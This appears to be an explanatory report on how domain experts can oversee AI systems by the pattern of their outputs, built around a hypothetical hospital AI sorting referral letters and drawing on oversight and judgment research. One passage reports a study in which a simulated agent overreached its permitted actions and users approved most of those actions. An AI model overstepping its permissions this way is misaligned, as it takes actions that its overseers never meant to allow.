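# Training Domain Experts to Oversee the Overall Behavior of AI Systems

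## What it means to oversee a pattern of decisions

Aggregate oversight means judging and correcting an AI system by the pattern of its outputs over many cases. In single-decision review, by contrast, a person checks one output and accepts or changes it, usually before it takes effect. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient's scan is doing single-decision review. A department's radiologists are doing aggregate oversight if they look back over three months of such reports, notice that the AI keeps missing small bleeds in older patients, and stop using it for that group.

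Doctors, judges and content moderators who work with AI are usually asked to check individual decisions. Overseeing the pattern of decisions is easier in one way, because they no longer have to catch every mistake. But they do have to say what the outputs should look like overall, draw a representative sample, and distinguish a real change from chance.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI sorts 1,000 referral letters from family doctors into urgent and routine each week. It marks 10% urgent and the other 900 routine. The hospital's doctors know that a few of those 900 should have been marked urgent, and they have agreed to accept at most 1%, or nine letters a week. The share of letters marked routine that should have been urgent is the miss rate, and the 1% limit is the doctors' tolerance. That limit and the expected 10% urgent rate form a simple intended pattern, which is a written, checkable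 description of what the experts want the outputs to look like over many cases.

### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it, and the oversight works if harm becomes less likely and less severe. Under this definition, an organization has to appoint overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, rather than treat anyone who is present as an overseer.

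Gaube and colleagues split oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, which includes single-decision review, a person halts or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. At the hospital, for example, a doctor opens a letter marked routine, sees that the patient is coughing blood and moves it to the urgent pile. In the systemic layer, where most aggregate oversight belongs, people look at many cases over days or weeks and change the system or its surroundings. They recalibrate or retrain the AI, redesign the task, or train the staff differently. In the compliance layer, officials enforce regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand that the model be retrained.

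People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist spots a wrong output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and rewrites the report. Meanwhile, a clinical safety officer watches trends on a dashboard and assesses how false alarms and missed findings are affecting treatment. A governance committee then limits the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. Monitoring then starts again, because the intervention has changed what people are monitoring. One person can also work in two layers, since the radiologist who overrides an output can report the odd pattern upward as well.

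Who should work in the systemic layer is less settled. Gaube and colleagues put developers there in their general scheme. In their hiring example, a technician monitors benchmarks and fairness measures while a hiring manager reviews applicants one by one. In their example on head CT scans, senior radiologists and safety teams are responsible, alongside system designers, for risks that are "not visible at the individual case level". In air traffic control, experienced controllers compare observations across sectors to find recurring errors.

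There are good reasons to involve domain experts. Suppose the share of letters marked urgent falls from 10% to 8% in March. A technician can see the fall but may not know the facts that determine whether it is a fault, such as a new walk-in clinic that now takes some of the urgent patients, or a new letter template that leaves out a symptom the AI relied on. Errors also differ in seriousness. Missing nine letters about stubborn rashes and missing nine about suspected cancer both give a miss rate of 1%, and Gaube and colleagues list the masking of clinically meaningful errors among the ways that aggregate monitoring tools fail. Accepting a 1% miss rate is also a clinical judgment about how much delay patients can bear. The experts still need the engineers, who are better placed to find out why the model changed and to repair it.

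The framework remains a proposal. The paper fills in its template for four fields (hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and radiology). This exercise suggests that the categories fit real work, and it exposed at least one case of confusion over who was responsible for what. The paper does not measure whether an organization that adopts the framework catches more errors.

### The record of checking one output at a time

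Much of the law on human oversight concerns oversight in real time. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, points out that monitoring can cover every output or only a sample. The EU's AI Act takes a narrower view of oversight, as something done during use by someone who can stop or override the system.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known criticism of this approach. Green sorted 41 policy documents from around the world by what they require of the human. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that the human may depart from the algorithm at their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input but do not define the term precisely.

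Green then compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms, and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone rubber-stamp the algorithm's output. Discretion does not help much because people tend to use it at the wrong moments, discounting good advice and following bad advice. Explanations of the algorithm's output, often proposed as part of "meaningful" oversight, can make people trust wrong advice more.

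Much of this comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. At the hospital, errors of omission are the dangerous ones, because a letter marked routine raises no alarm. Green reports that training reduces automation bias somewhat but does not remove it.

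Green thinks the result is a false sense of security. Agencies adopt poor algorithms because they expect a human to catch the mistakes, and when the human misses them, the frontline worker gets the blame rather than the people who bought the system. Green proposes institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring after adoption, for example by tracking overrides to look for racial disparities.

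That last duty is aggregate oversight under another name, though it is a small part of the proposal. The rest of Green's evidence bears on aggregate oversight only indirectly, because Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment of a particular decision. The evidence gives a reason to look for an alternative but doesn't show whether aggregate oversight works. One of the objections also applies to aggregate oversight, since a committee with a dashboard can make a bad system look respectable as easily as a clerk with an override button can. The evidence on single decisions is also not entirely negative. Green cites studies in which people did better with an algorithm when they had to commit to a first answer before seeing its suggestion.

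Newer evidence comes from software development, where AI agents write code and ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request asks for a review of a single decision, and there are a great many requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the answers. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, and others blamed deadlines.

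Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, and that designers should not treat it as a sign of what users want. Their respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share of inattentive approvals could well be higher than reported. Still, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Industry figures are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the coding tool. Anthropic has a product to promote, and the post argues for a setting that spares users most of these prompts. But the bigger difficulty is that the approval rate depends on the base rate, which is how common harmless requests are among all requests. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them.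 Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The same problem arises in policing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises EU institutions' use of personal data, mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that this may reflect trust in the tool or a lack of independent judgment. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which, so someone has to review many of the accepted outputs together to find out how many were wrong.

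Advance rules and after-the-fact checks are not necessarily better than approving each action. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Humans explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached, but the policies that users wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than action-by-action approval did.

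### Why reading letters does not reveal a change

The hospital's doctors can't reliably tell whether the pattern has changed by reading a small sample of letters. Suppose one of them reads 50 randomly chosen letters marked routine every Friday. If the miss rate is *r*, the chance that all 50 are correctly marked is (1 − *r*)^50. At the tolerated rate of 1%, that is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the miss rate has doubled to 2%, it is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

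| Misses among 50 letters | If the miss rate is 1% | If the miss rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
| One | 31% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

So a doctor whose AI has begun to miss twice as many urgent letters still has a better than one-in-three chance of finding no misses on Friday. Finding one miss is even weaker evidence, because it happens almost as often at 1% as at 2%. A sample of 50 letters also can't show a rate of 1%, since one miss in 50 is already 2%. This is sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the whole, and reading the letters more carefully doesn't reduce it.

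The table also overstates how many misses the doctor will catch, because it assumes that the doctor recognizes every one. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their experience. The word "routine" at the top of a letter can bias a doctor in the same way. If automation bias leads the doctor to overlook half of the misses, the chance of a clean Friday at a true miss rate of 2% goes back up to 61%, the same as for a careful reader checking a system within tolerance.

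Drift, a change over time in the inputs, the model's behavior or its accuracy, can also push the hospital past its tolerance with no change to the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters are urgent and the AI catches 91 of them. It misses nine and wrongly marks nine harmless letters urgent, so the routine pile holds 900 letters with a miss rate of 1%. A bad winter then doubles the number of urgent letters to 200 in 1,000. The AI still catches 91% of them, but it now misses 18. The routine pile shrinks to about 810 letters, and its miss rate rises to 2.2%. Each missed letter looks just like the ones the AI missed in autumn, because the change is in the base rate of urgent letters, which can't be seen in any single letter.

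The base rate can also make a bad system look good. In an ordinary week, an AI that marked every letter routine would be right about 90% of the time but miss every urgent patient.

### The patients in the meantime

The EDPS, by contrast, considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. When reviewers look at a sample afterwards, the harm may already have happened. Nobody may notice errors in cases outside the sample, and if the system does worse for some group, people in that group may have no immediate way to correct it.

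At the hospital, for example, if the miss rate stays at 2% for four weeks before anyone is sure of it, 72 urgent letters will have gone into the routine queue, 36 more than the doctors had agreed to accept. Even a system that stays exactly at the miss rate the doctors accepted delays nine urgent patients a week, and an accurate estimate of that rate doesn't help them. Scholars of online speech similarly disagree about whether reviewing a platform's decisions in bulk is fair to the individual user.

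On the other hand, to catch all nine in real time, doctors would have to read all 900 routine letters closely every week, and the approval studies give little reason to expect close reading to last when nearly every letter is fine. It would also remove most of the benefit of using the AI. The EDPS accepts that sampling may be the only practical choice when there are many cases. It asks reviewers to make the sample representative, look harder at risky or low-confidence cases, use what they find to improve the system and the training of its operators, and be open about the method. The hospital could follow that advice by having a doctor read every letter on which the AI is unsure before it joins the queue, and by drawing a random sample from the rest to estimate the miss rate. The doctor's reading would protect at least some of that week's patients, while the sample would help measure how often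 the AI is confident but wrong, since those letters never reach that doctor.

Both jobs face a doubt raised in 1983 by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes. She wrote that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can at best judge at "some meta level" whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, since the computer was given the job because it was better at it. The hospital's doctors are in a better position, because they can read a letter in a few minutes and say whether it is urgent. Their difficulty is with the other 899 letters, and with judging a rate from a run of cases. Psychologists have tested in experiments how well people can judge such rates.

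## How well people judge patterns across many cases

In *Man as an Intuitive Statistician* (1967), the psychologists Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed studies in which people watched a series of events, such as lights of two colors coming on, and then estimated the share of each kind. People's estimates of proportions and averages were close to correct, but they were worse at judging how much the cases varied, and they changed their minds too slowly when new evidence came in.

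People can also judge an average at a glance. In 2001 Dan Ariely briefly showed people sets of circles of different sizes. They judged the average size quite accurately but could hardly tell whether a particular circle had been in the set. Phillips, Slepian and Hughes (2018) found a similar ability with groups of faces. Across nine studies, observers quickly and accurately judged how diverse a group was in race and gender and how much its members differed in dominance, even when the faces appeared only for a moment.

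A doctor who leafs through a week of sorted letters would probably notice if the AI had marked 20% of them urgent instead of 10%. The miss rate is harder to judge, because an urgent letter wrongly marked routine looks like every other routine letter until someone reads it and decides that it was urgent. Being good at estimating proportions helps only once the doctor has correctly classified enough letters.

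### Small samples and real changes

People tend to think they have enough cases when they don't. For *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 84 psychologists at professional meetings, all of whom used statistics in their work. The psychologists had to imagine an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. They then estimated how likely it was that another 10 people would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only nine of the 84 said anything between 40% and 60%.

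In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman published a similar question about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys? Of 95 students, 53 said the two would be about the same. The small hospital would have about twice as many such days, because the share of boys varies more from day to day when there are fewer births.

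Overseers meet this problem whenever they break a total into parts. Suppose ten small specialties each have 20 letters in the routine pile every week, and the AI's true miss rate is 1% in all of them. A single miss gives a specialty a 5% miss rate for the week, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the ten will have a miss. Doctors who trust small samples will investigate a different specialty almost every week.

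The opposite mistake is to miss a change that has happened. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu showed people a series of red and blue balls drawn from a source that might switch to a different mix. The participants knew how likely a switch was and how much the two mixes differed, and after each ball they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. They paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the conditions that produced them, so they overreacted when switches were rare and the balls were weak evidence, and underreacted when switches were common and the balls were strong evidence.

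At the hospital, the same Friday sample should lead doctors to different conclusions depending on how likely it already was that the miss rate had doubled. Two or more misses among 50 letters are about three times as likely at a miss rate of 2% as at 1%. If, in a quiet month, there is only a 2% chance that the rate has doubled, a sample with two or more misses should raise that chance to about 6%. If the vendor has just installed a major update, and 30% of such updates double the miss rate, the same sample should raise the chance to about 56%. Massey and Wu's results suggest that doctors would react too similarly in the two situations.

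### When errors are rare

As an AI improves, its reviewers find problems less often, and this makes them search less thoroughly. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modeled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did, because they had got used to finding nothing and stopped searching too soon.

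Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a breast screening practice, where fewer than 1% of cases are cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a single set, so that half the cases they saw were cancers, they missed 12%.

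Urgent letters in the hospital's routine pile are about as rare. If the doctors overlook 30% of them, a true miss rate of 1.4% will look like 1%.

People can also overcount something as it becomes rare. David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some people, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% during the experiment, and they started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them or paying them to stay consistent made little difference. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces as these became rare, and when they acted as an ethics committee that saw fewer unethical research proposals over time.

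So if the hospital's AI improves, its doctors may begin to count borderline letters as misses, and the recorded miss rate will stay flat while the real one falls. This is compatible with Wolfe's results because the tasks differ. Wolfe's volunteers failed to find a tool they would have recognized, while Levari's saw the dot and had to decide how to classify it. A doctor could make both errors in one morning, skimming past a line about weight loss in one letter and marking a doubtful headache as urgent in another. The recorded rate could therefore be too high or too low. The doctors could check whether their standard has changed by regrading a batch of last year's letters without seeing the old grades.

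### From the cases seen to the cases not seen

An overseer also has to form a view about cases that nobody has read. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. The function gives the probability that a person assigns to a model answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

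Vafa and colleagues asked online volunteers how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revisions, so the researchers favored pairs that were likely to produce them. They also trained BERT, an older, fairly small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

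These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to give the model. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. If *p*(*x*) is the share of question *x* in the benchmark, and *t*(*x*) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the sum of *p*(*x*)·*t*(*x*). When people choose the questions, *p*(*x*) is replaced by *h*(*x*), the share of question *x* among the questions they give the model, and *h* depends on what they have seen the model do. A better model answers more questions correctly, but it can also lead people to give it questions it will get wrong.

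Suppose version A of the hospital's AI sorts heart letters well and all others badly. The doctors can see this and use it only for heart letters. Version B sorts heart letters just as well, and cancer letters too, but sorts letters about children badly. After watching it succeed in two specialties, the doctors give it the letters about children as well. Version B is at least as good as version A on every letter, yet it makes more mistakes per letter on the work it is given.

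Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by comparing each model's answers with the beliefs people would form about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means a better match, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for users who hand over a question when they are at least 50% sure of a correct answer. For users who insist on 99%, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and the small model Alpaca scored best (0.392). That gap is small, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates, not reports from people who had used the eight models. But doctors who accept a miss rate of at most 1% are at the strict end, where the more capable GPT-4 lost its advantage.

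Part of the problem may be that people expect an AI to be equally good at everything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Since then, researchers have run several tests with newer models or with controlled errors. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made economic choices, such as between a safe and a risky reward, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. They earned a bonus for good predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Each person also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose as they had.

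GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think the second tendency will probably last, since it doesn't depend on how good the model is. Two doctors who disagree about whether a month of headaches is urgent may each expect the AI to agree with them, and at least one of them will be wrong.

People respond to an AI's error rate, though perhaps not strongly enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults how an AI tool did on ten diagram-drawing tasks, of which it failed one, three or five, depending on the group. Participants then saw a summary of the results and could bid to use the tool on new tasks, each worth 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

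If the tool kept succeeding at the rate each group had seen, the expected reward was 45, 35 and 25 cents. The expected reward fell by 20 cents between the best and worst groups, while bids fell by six. Part of this gap may come from people's doubts about their own instructions to the tool, which also affected success. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but they found no significant difference in the bids (23 and 25 cents). A doctor would want to pay more attention to how hard the failed cases were, because an AI that misses a textbook case of appendicitis has a different fault from one that misses a rare disease, even if the miss rates are equal.

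General impressions are even less informative. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked on three tasks with one of six language models, after reading a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt while using it predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they did on the tasks did not. A hospital that surveys its doctors on whether they like the AI will learn little about its miss rate.

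Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, so the results may not fully apply to doctors or judges. Expertise surely helps in recognizing an urgent letter, but the psychologists and radiologists made the same kinds of errors about samples and rare targets as everyone else. A study by He and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better. Training aimed at these errors might reduce them more than years of ordinary practice.

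### One case at a time, or all in one table

How people receive the cases can affect whether they see a pattern at all. The psychologist Faye Crosby and her colleagues tested this in the 1980s with an imaginary company that underpaid women in all ten of its departments. According to Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, half of the students saw the sex, performance and pay data for every department in one large table, and the other half saw the same data one department at a time. The students with the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

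*Cognitive limitations and affirmative action* (Cordova, 1992) followed this up. According to Opotow (1992), in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, people could recognize the gap in pay in either format, but only those who saw the data together attributed it to sex discrimination. In any one department, there may be an innocent reason why a woman earns less, and such reasons become implausible only when the gap recurs across departments. A doctor who reads one letter at a time may likewise see that an elderly patient with vague symptoms has gone to the routine pile and find that reasonable in each of 21 similar cases.

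A table doesn't always make unfairness easy to see either. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, people again studied ten departments of an imaginary company. They easily saw the unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They had more trouble when the better-qualified sex earned more, but not as much more as its qualifications justified.

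*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to an overseer's work. Laypeople recruited online first learned a company's rule for basing pay raises on three performance scores. They then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, one at a time, and flagged those that looked biased. Each decision came with the employee's name, photograph and scores. In the first study, 247 people did this reasonably well, flagging on average roughly three-quarters of the unjust decisions and one in six of the just ones.

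Afterwards, the participants rated the whole panel for bias on a scale from 0 (favoring women) to 4 (favoring men), where 2 meant no bias. The second and third studies, with 487 people each, varied what the panel had done.

| What the panel did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Favored men | 3.01 |
| Favored women to the same extent | 1.62 |
| Made as many unjust decisions for each sex | 2.24 |

The participants noticed the bias in favor of men but much less of the equally strong bias in favor of women, and they saw a slight bias where there was none. Their expectations about pay had influenced how they saw the panel.

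The fourth study is more worrying. 240 participants saw a panel assign imaginary trainees to one of two equally attractive departments. The panel's mistakes followed a strict rule, with wrongly placed women always going to one department and wrongly placed men to the other. The participants were better at spotting individual mistakes than people in the pay studies, but they almost completely missed the rule. They rated how often the panel made each mistake with women on a scale from 0 (never) to 6 (always), and gave 2.95 to the mistake it often made and 2.94 to the one it never made. With the pay raises that favored men, the corresponding ratings were 3.54 and 2.20. Jakob and colleagues suggest that stereotypes direct people's attention to certain patterns, and that people hardly learn a pattern when no stereotype draws their attention to it.

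An AI's errors needn't follow any stereotype. It might miss urgent letters mainly from clinics that use a particular dictation program, because the program puts the symptoms at the end. Doctors could correct each of those misses and never notice what the letters had in common. A table of misses by dictation program would make the pattern obvious, but someone has to think of making one.

### What a summary can hide

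A summary of decisions can also show the people selected, the people rejected, or both, and this choice alone can change the verdict. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments on this effect. In the first, 448 Americans read about a school principal who had hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs. The applicants were 20% women and 80% men, and equally qualified. One group learned that 20% of the people hired were women, and the other that 20% of the people rejected were women. Each fact implies the other, since the principal had hired women and men at the same rate. Yet the first group thought the principal discriminated against women, and the second group thought the principal discriminated against men.

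Hsee and Li explain this by two habits. People neglect the group they don't see, either those hired or those rejected, and they compare the makeup of the group they do see with an even split. Women are 30 percentage points short of half among the people hired, which looks bad for them, and also among the people rejected, which looks good for them. The effect disappears when the applicants are evenly split, as happened in one of the later experiments. It reversed when nobody would expect an even split, as with applicants from Rhode Island and from the other 49 states.

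The effect appeared even among people who understood the task and could do the arithmetic. In a version with 306 participants and a reward for accuracy, almost 96% passed the comprehension questions and could work out the missing side when asked, yet they still showed the effect. The effect also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could replace a research assistant who was going to grade their essays. The assistant had passed 18 Biden supporters and six Trump supporters, and had failed the same number from each group. Among Biden supporters, 11% of those who saw the passes wanted a new grader, compared with 51% of those who saw the failures.

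The same confusion could easily arise at the hospital. Suppose 300 of the week's 1,000 letters are about men and 700 are about women, the two groups are equally ill, and the AI marks 10% of each urgent. The urgent pile holds 30 letters about men and 70 about women, and the routine pile 270 and 630. A doctor who sees a summary of the urgent pile may suspect that the AI neglects men, while a colleague who sees one of the routine pile may suspect that it neglects women. Either might ask the vendor to correct a bias that doesn't exist.

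A simple remedy is to have people work out the figures for the other side before they judge. In an experiment by Hsee and Li with 604 people, the framing effect vanished among those asked to do this, while merely asking people to think about the information did nothing. The hospital's summary should therefore give the figures for both piles and for all the letters that came in, and the doctors should compare how often each group is marked urgent.

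Showing both sides won't help if the total mixes groups that differ. Suppose the routine pile in May holds 400 skin letters with two misses and 500 chest letters with ten. The overall miss rate is 12 in 900, or 1.3%. In June the hospital sends most chest patients elsewhere, and the pile holds 800 skin letters with six misses and 100 chest letters with three. The overall rate falls to 1%, just within tolerance, even though the AI has become worse at both kinds of letter. Its miss rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.75% on skin letters and from 2% to 3% on chest letters. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Its best-known case is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where women were admitted at a lower rate overall largely because they applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

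Showing odds as percentages or as counts can affect people's decisions. In *The Format in Which Uncertainty Information Is Presented Affects Decision Biases*, people chose between gambles whose odds appeared as percentages, as frequencies such as 16 in 20, or as 20 outcomes shown one by one or all at once. Percentages weakened one well-known inconsistency in people's choices but strengthened another, and no format was best for everything.

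Summaries thus let people see patterns that they miss when cases arrive one at a time, but they can also mislead in ways that depend on the choice of groups, comparison and format. If the hospital's doctors make these choices only after seeing the figures, they can find a way of dividing the letters that makes almost any month look good or bad. They need to decide beforehand which groups to compare and what difference would worry them.

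## Stating the pattern the experts intend

"The AI should sort letters correctly" is too vague for anyone to check. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a documentation template for people who use one AI model to grade another. Users first write down what they are trying to evaluate and what a perfect result would look like. They then define the concept, turn it into explicit criteria and note what the criteria leave out. *LLJ Cards* also warns users not to choose what to evaluate based on what the grading tool can do.

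The hospital's doctors could easily make that mistake, because the letters marked urgent are easy to count. But an AI that marked 100 of the 1,000 letters urgent at random would also meet the expected 10%. It would catch about ten of the 100 urgent letters and leave the other 90 among the 900 marked routine, so the miss rate among letters marked routine would be 10%. The doctors therefore need several statements that check one another.

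| Part of the intended pattern | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Written rule | A letter is urgent if a specialist should see the patient within two weeks |
| Reference set | 200 past letters with agreed answers, 80 of them borderline |
| Expected rates | 10% urgent overall: 20% of chest letters, 4% of skin letters, 10% of the rest |
| Tolerances | At most 1% of letters marked routine should have been urgent, and at most 20% of letters marked urgent should have been routine |
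| Never | A letter that mentions coughing blood or sudden loss of vision goes to the routine pile |

The expected rates describe a normal week. If the AI marks 30% of chest letters urgent in January, the doctors should find out why, but the AI may be right, because pneumonia may be more common then. But if the AI exceeds a tolerance, something has to change. The last row sets a tolerance of zero. Without it, the AI could send a patient who is coughing blood to the routine pile every week and stay within its nine permitted misses.

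The doctors can't set the two tolerances separately. Suppose the AI now marks 100 letters urgent, nine of them wrongly, and misses nine. To cut the misses to four, the vendor might have to make it so cautious that it marks 140 letters urgent, 44 of them wrongly. The miss rate would fall to about 0.5%, but 31% of the urgent pile would be false alarms, over the 20% limit, and the truly urgent patients would wait longer behind them.

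### Choosing the reference letters

A reference set is a collection of cases whose answers experts have agreed on. The hospital can use it to check the AI or a new grader. The set needs borderline cases, such as a three-week cough in a 45-year-old smoker, because obvious ones show little about where the doctors draw the line. But the doctors shouldn't use it to estimate the weekly miss rate, because its letters are harder than usual.

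Sanchez and Yu's *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) is about methods for explaining how a model reaches its outputs, but its advice on choosing examples also applies here. They recommend concentrating on cases close to the model's decision boundary and on high-risk groups, and recording how the examples were chosen and what was left out. They also want experts to review blind, with some deliberately poor examples mixed in. At the hospital, the doctors would agree on the answers without seeing whether the AI had marked each letter urgent.

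Collecting good examples can be the hardest part. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted to record real advice sessions but decided against it because recording might have discouraged lecturers from coming. Four staged conversations produced too little material, so the team had 18 teaching experts type answers to a simulated lecturer, which produced just over 130 dialogues.

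The team used AI to expand these to 1,000 for training the chatbot and did not evaluate the added dialogues directly. A hospital has real letters in its files, so it has less reason to invent any. If its doctors add AI-written letters to cover rare diseases, they should check each one, because wrong answers would make the reference set less reliable.

### Criteria drift

The doctors will probably revise their first draft once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out those criteria.

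In one study, nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades on sample outputs, and picks the automatic checks that best match the grades. In the sample task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Seven began with criteria, mostly the tool's suggestions, and two began by grading.

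Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, had required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model fell short, they wanted to require only that most were. Another was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

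One participant gave some outputs a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. A participant who had started with the criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

A single session with nine developers is weak evidence about doctors, who have referral guidelines and years of practice to start from. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

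The experts in the chatbot project changed their criteria less. In three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, they edited criteria that the developers had drafted from online guides. They then saw the chatbot's answers next to scores from an AI judge, a model that grades another model's outputs against written criteria. Where they disagreed with the scores, they clarified wording, adjusted scales and added context, but made no major changes. Experts may have firmer criteria, but Szymanski and colleagues point out that these experts could not see how an edit changed the scores, which limited them to small corrections.

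Revising criteria after seeing outputs is also risky. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realized that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. The hospital's doctors can guard against this by writing down the reason for each change. They would be justified in relaxing a rule because a patient with a stable hernia can wait, but not because the AI keeps getting hernias wrong.

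### Draft, grade, revise, regrade

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people should refine criteria and grade outputs together. At the hospital, this could work as follows.

1. The doctors draft the rule about two weeks and the list of outputs that must never occur.
2. They grade 40 letters from both piles separately, and note every letter on which the rule gives no clear answer.
3. They meet and revise. Suppose three letters contain too little information to judge. The doctors add a rule that such letters count as urgent until someone has phoned the family doctor.
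4. They regrade all 40 letters under the new rule, because some of the earlier grades are now wrong.
5. They repeat this with new letters until a batch leads to no further changes, then date the document and use it.

The doctors need fresh letters to estimate the AI's miss rate, because letters that helped shape the rules can't provide a fair test. When they change a rule, they should recalculate the earlier figures. Otherwise, the miss rate could jump in May simply because the doctors began to count incomplete letters as urgent. A new version of the AI is a reason to repeat the exercise, since it may make mistakes that the doctors haven't thought about.

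A revised rule also needs testing. In the user study for *Evalet* (2025), a tool for inspecting AI judges' evaluations, participants rewrote criteria to correct an AI judge's known errors. The researchers then applied each person's new criteria to ten outputs known to cause those errors, running each output three times because the judge's answers varied even with identical input. The hospital could give its new rule and the three incomplete letters to a doctor who missed the meeting and see whether that doctor reaches the intended answer.

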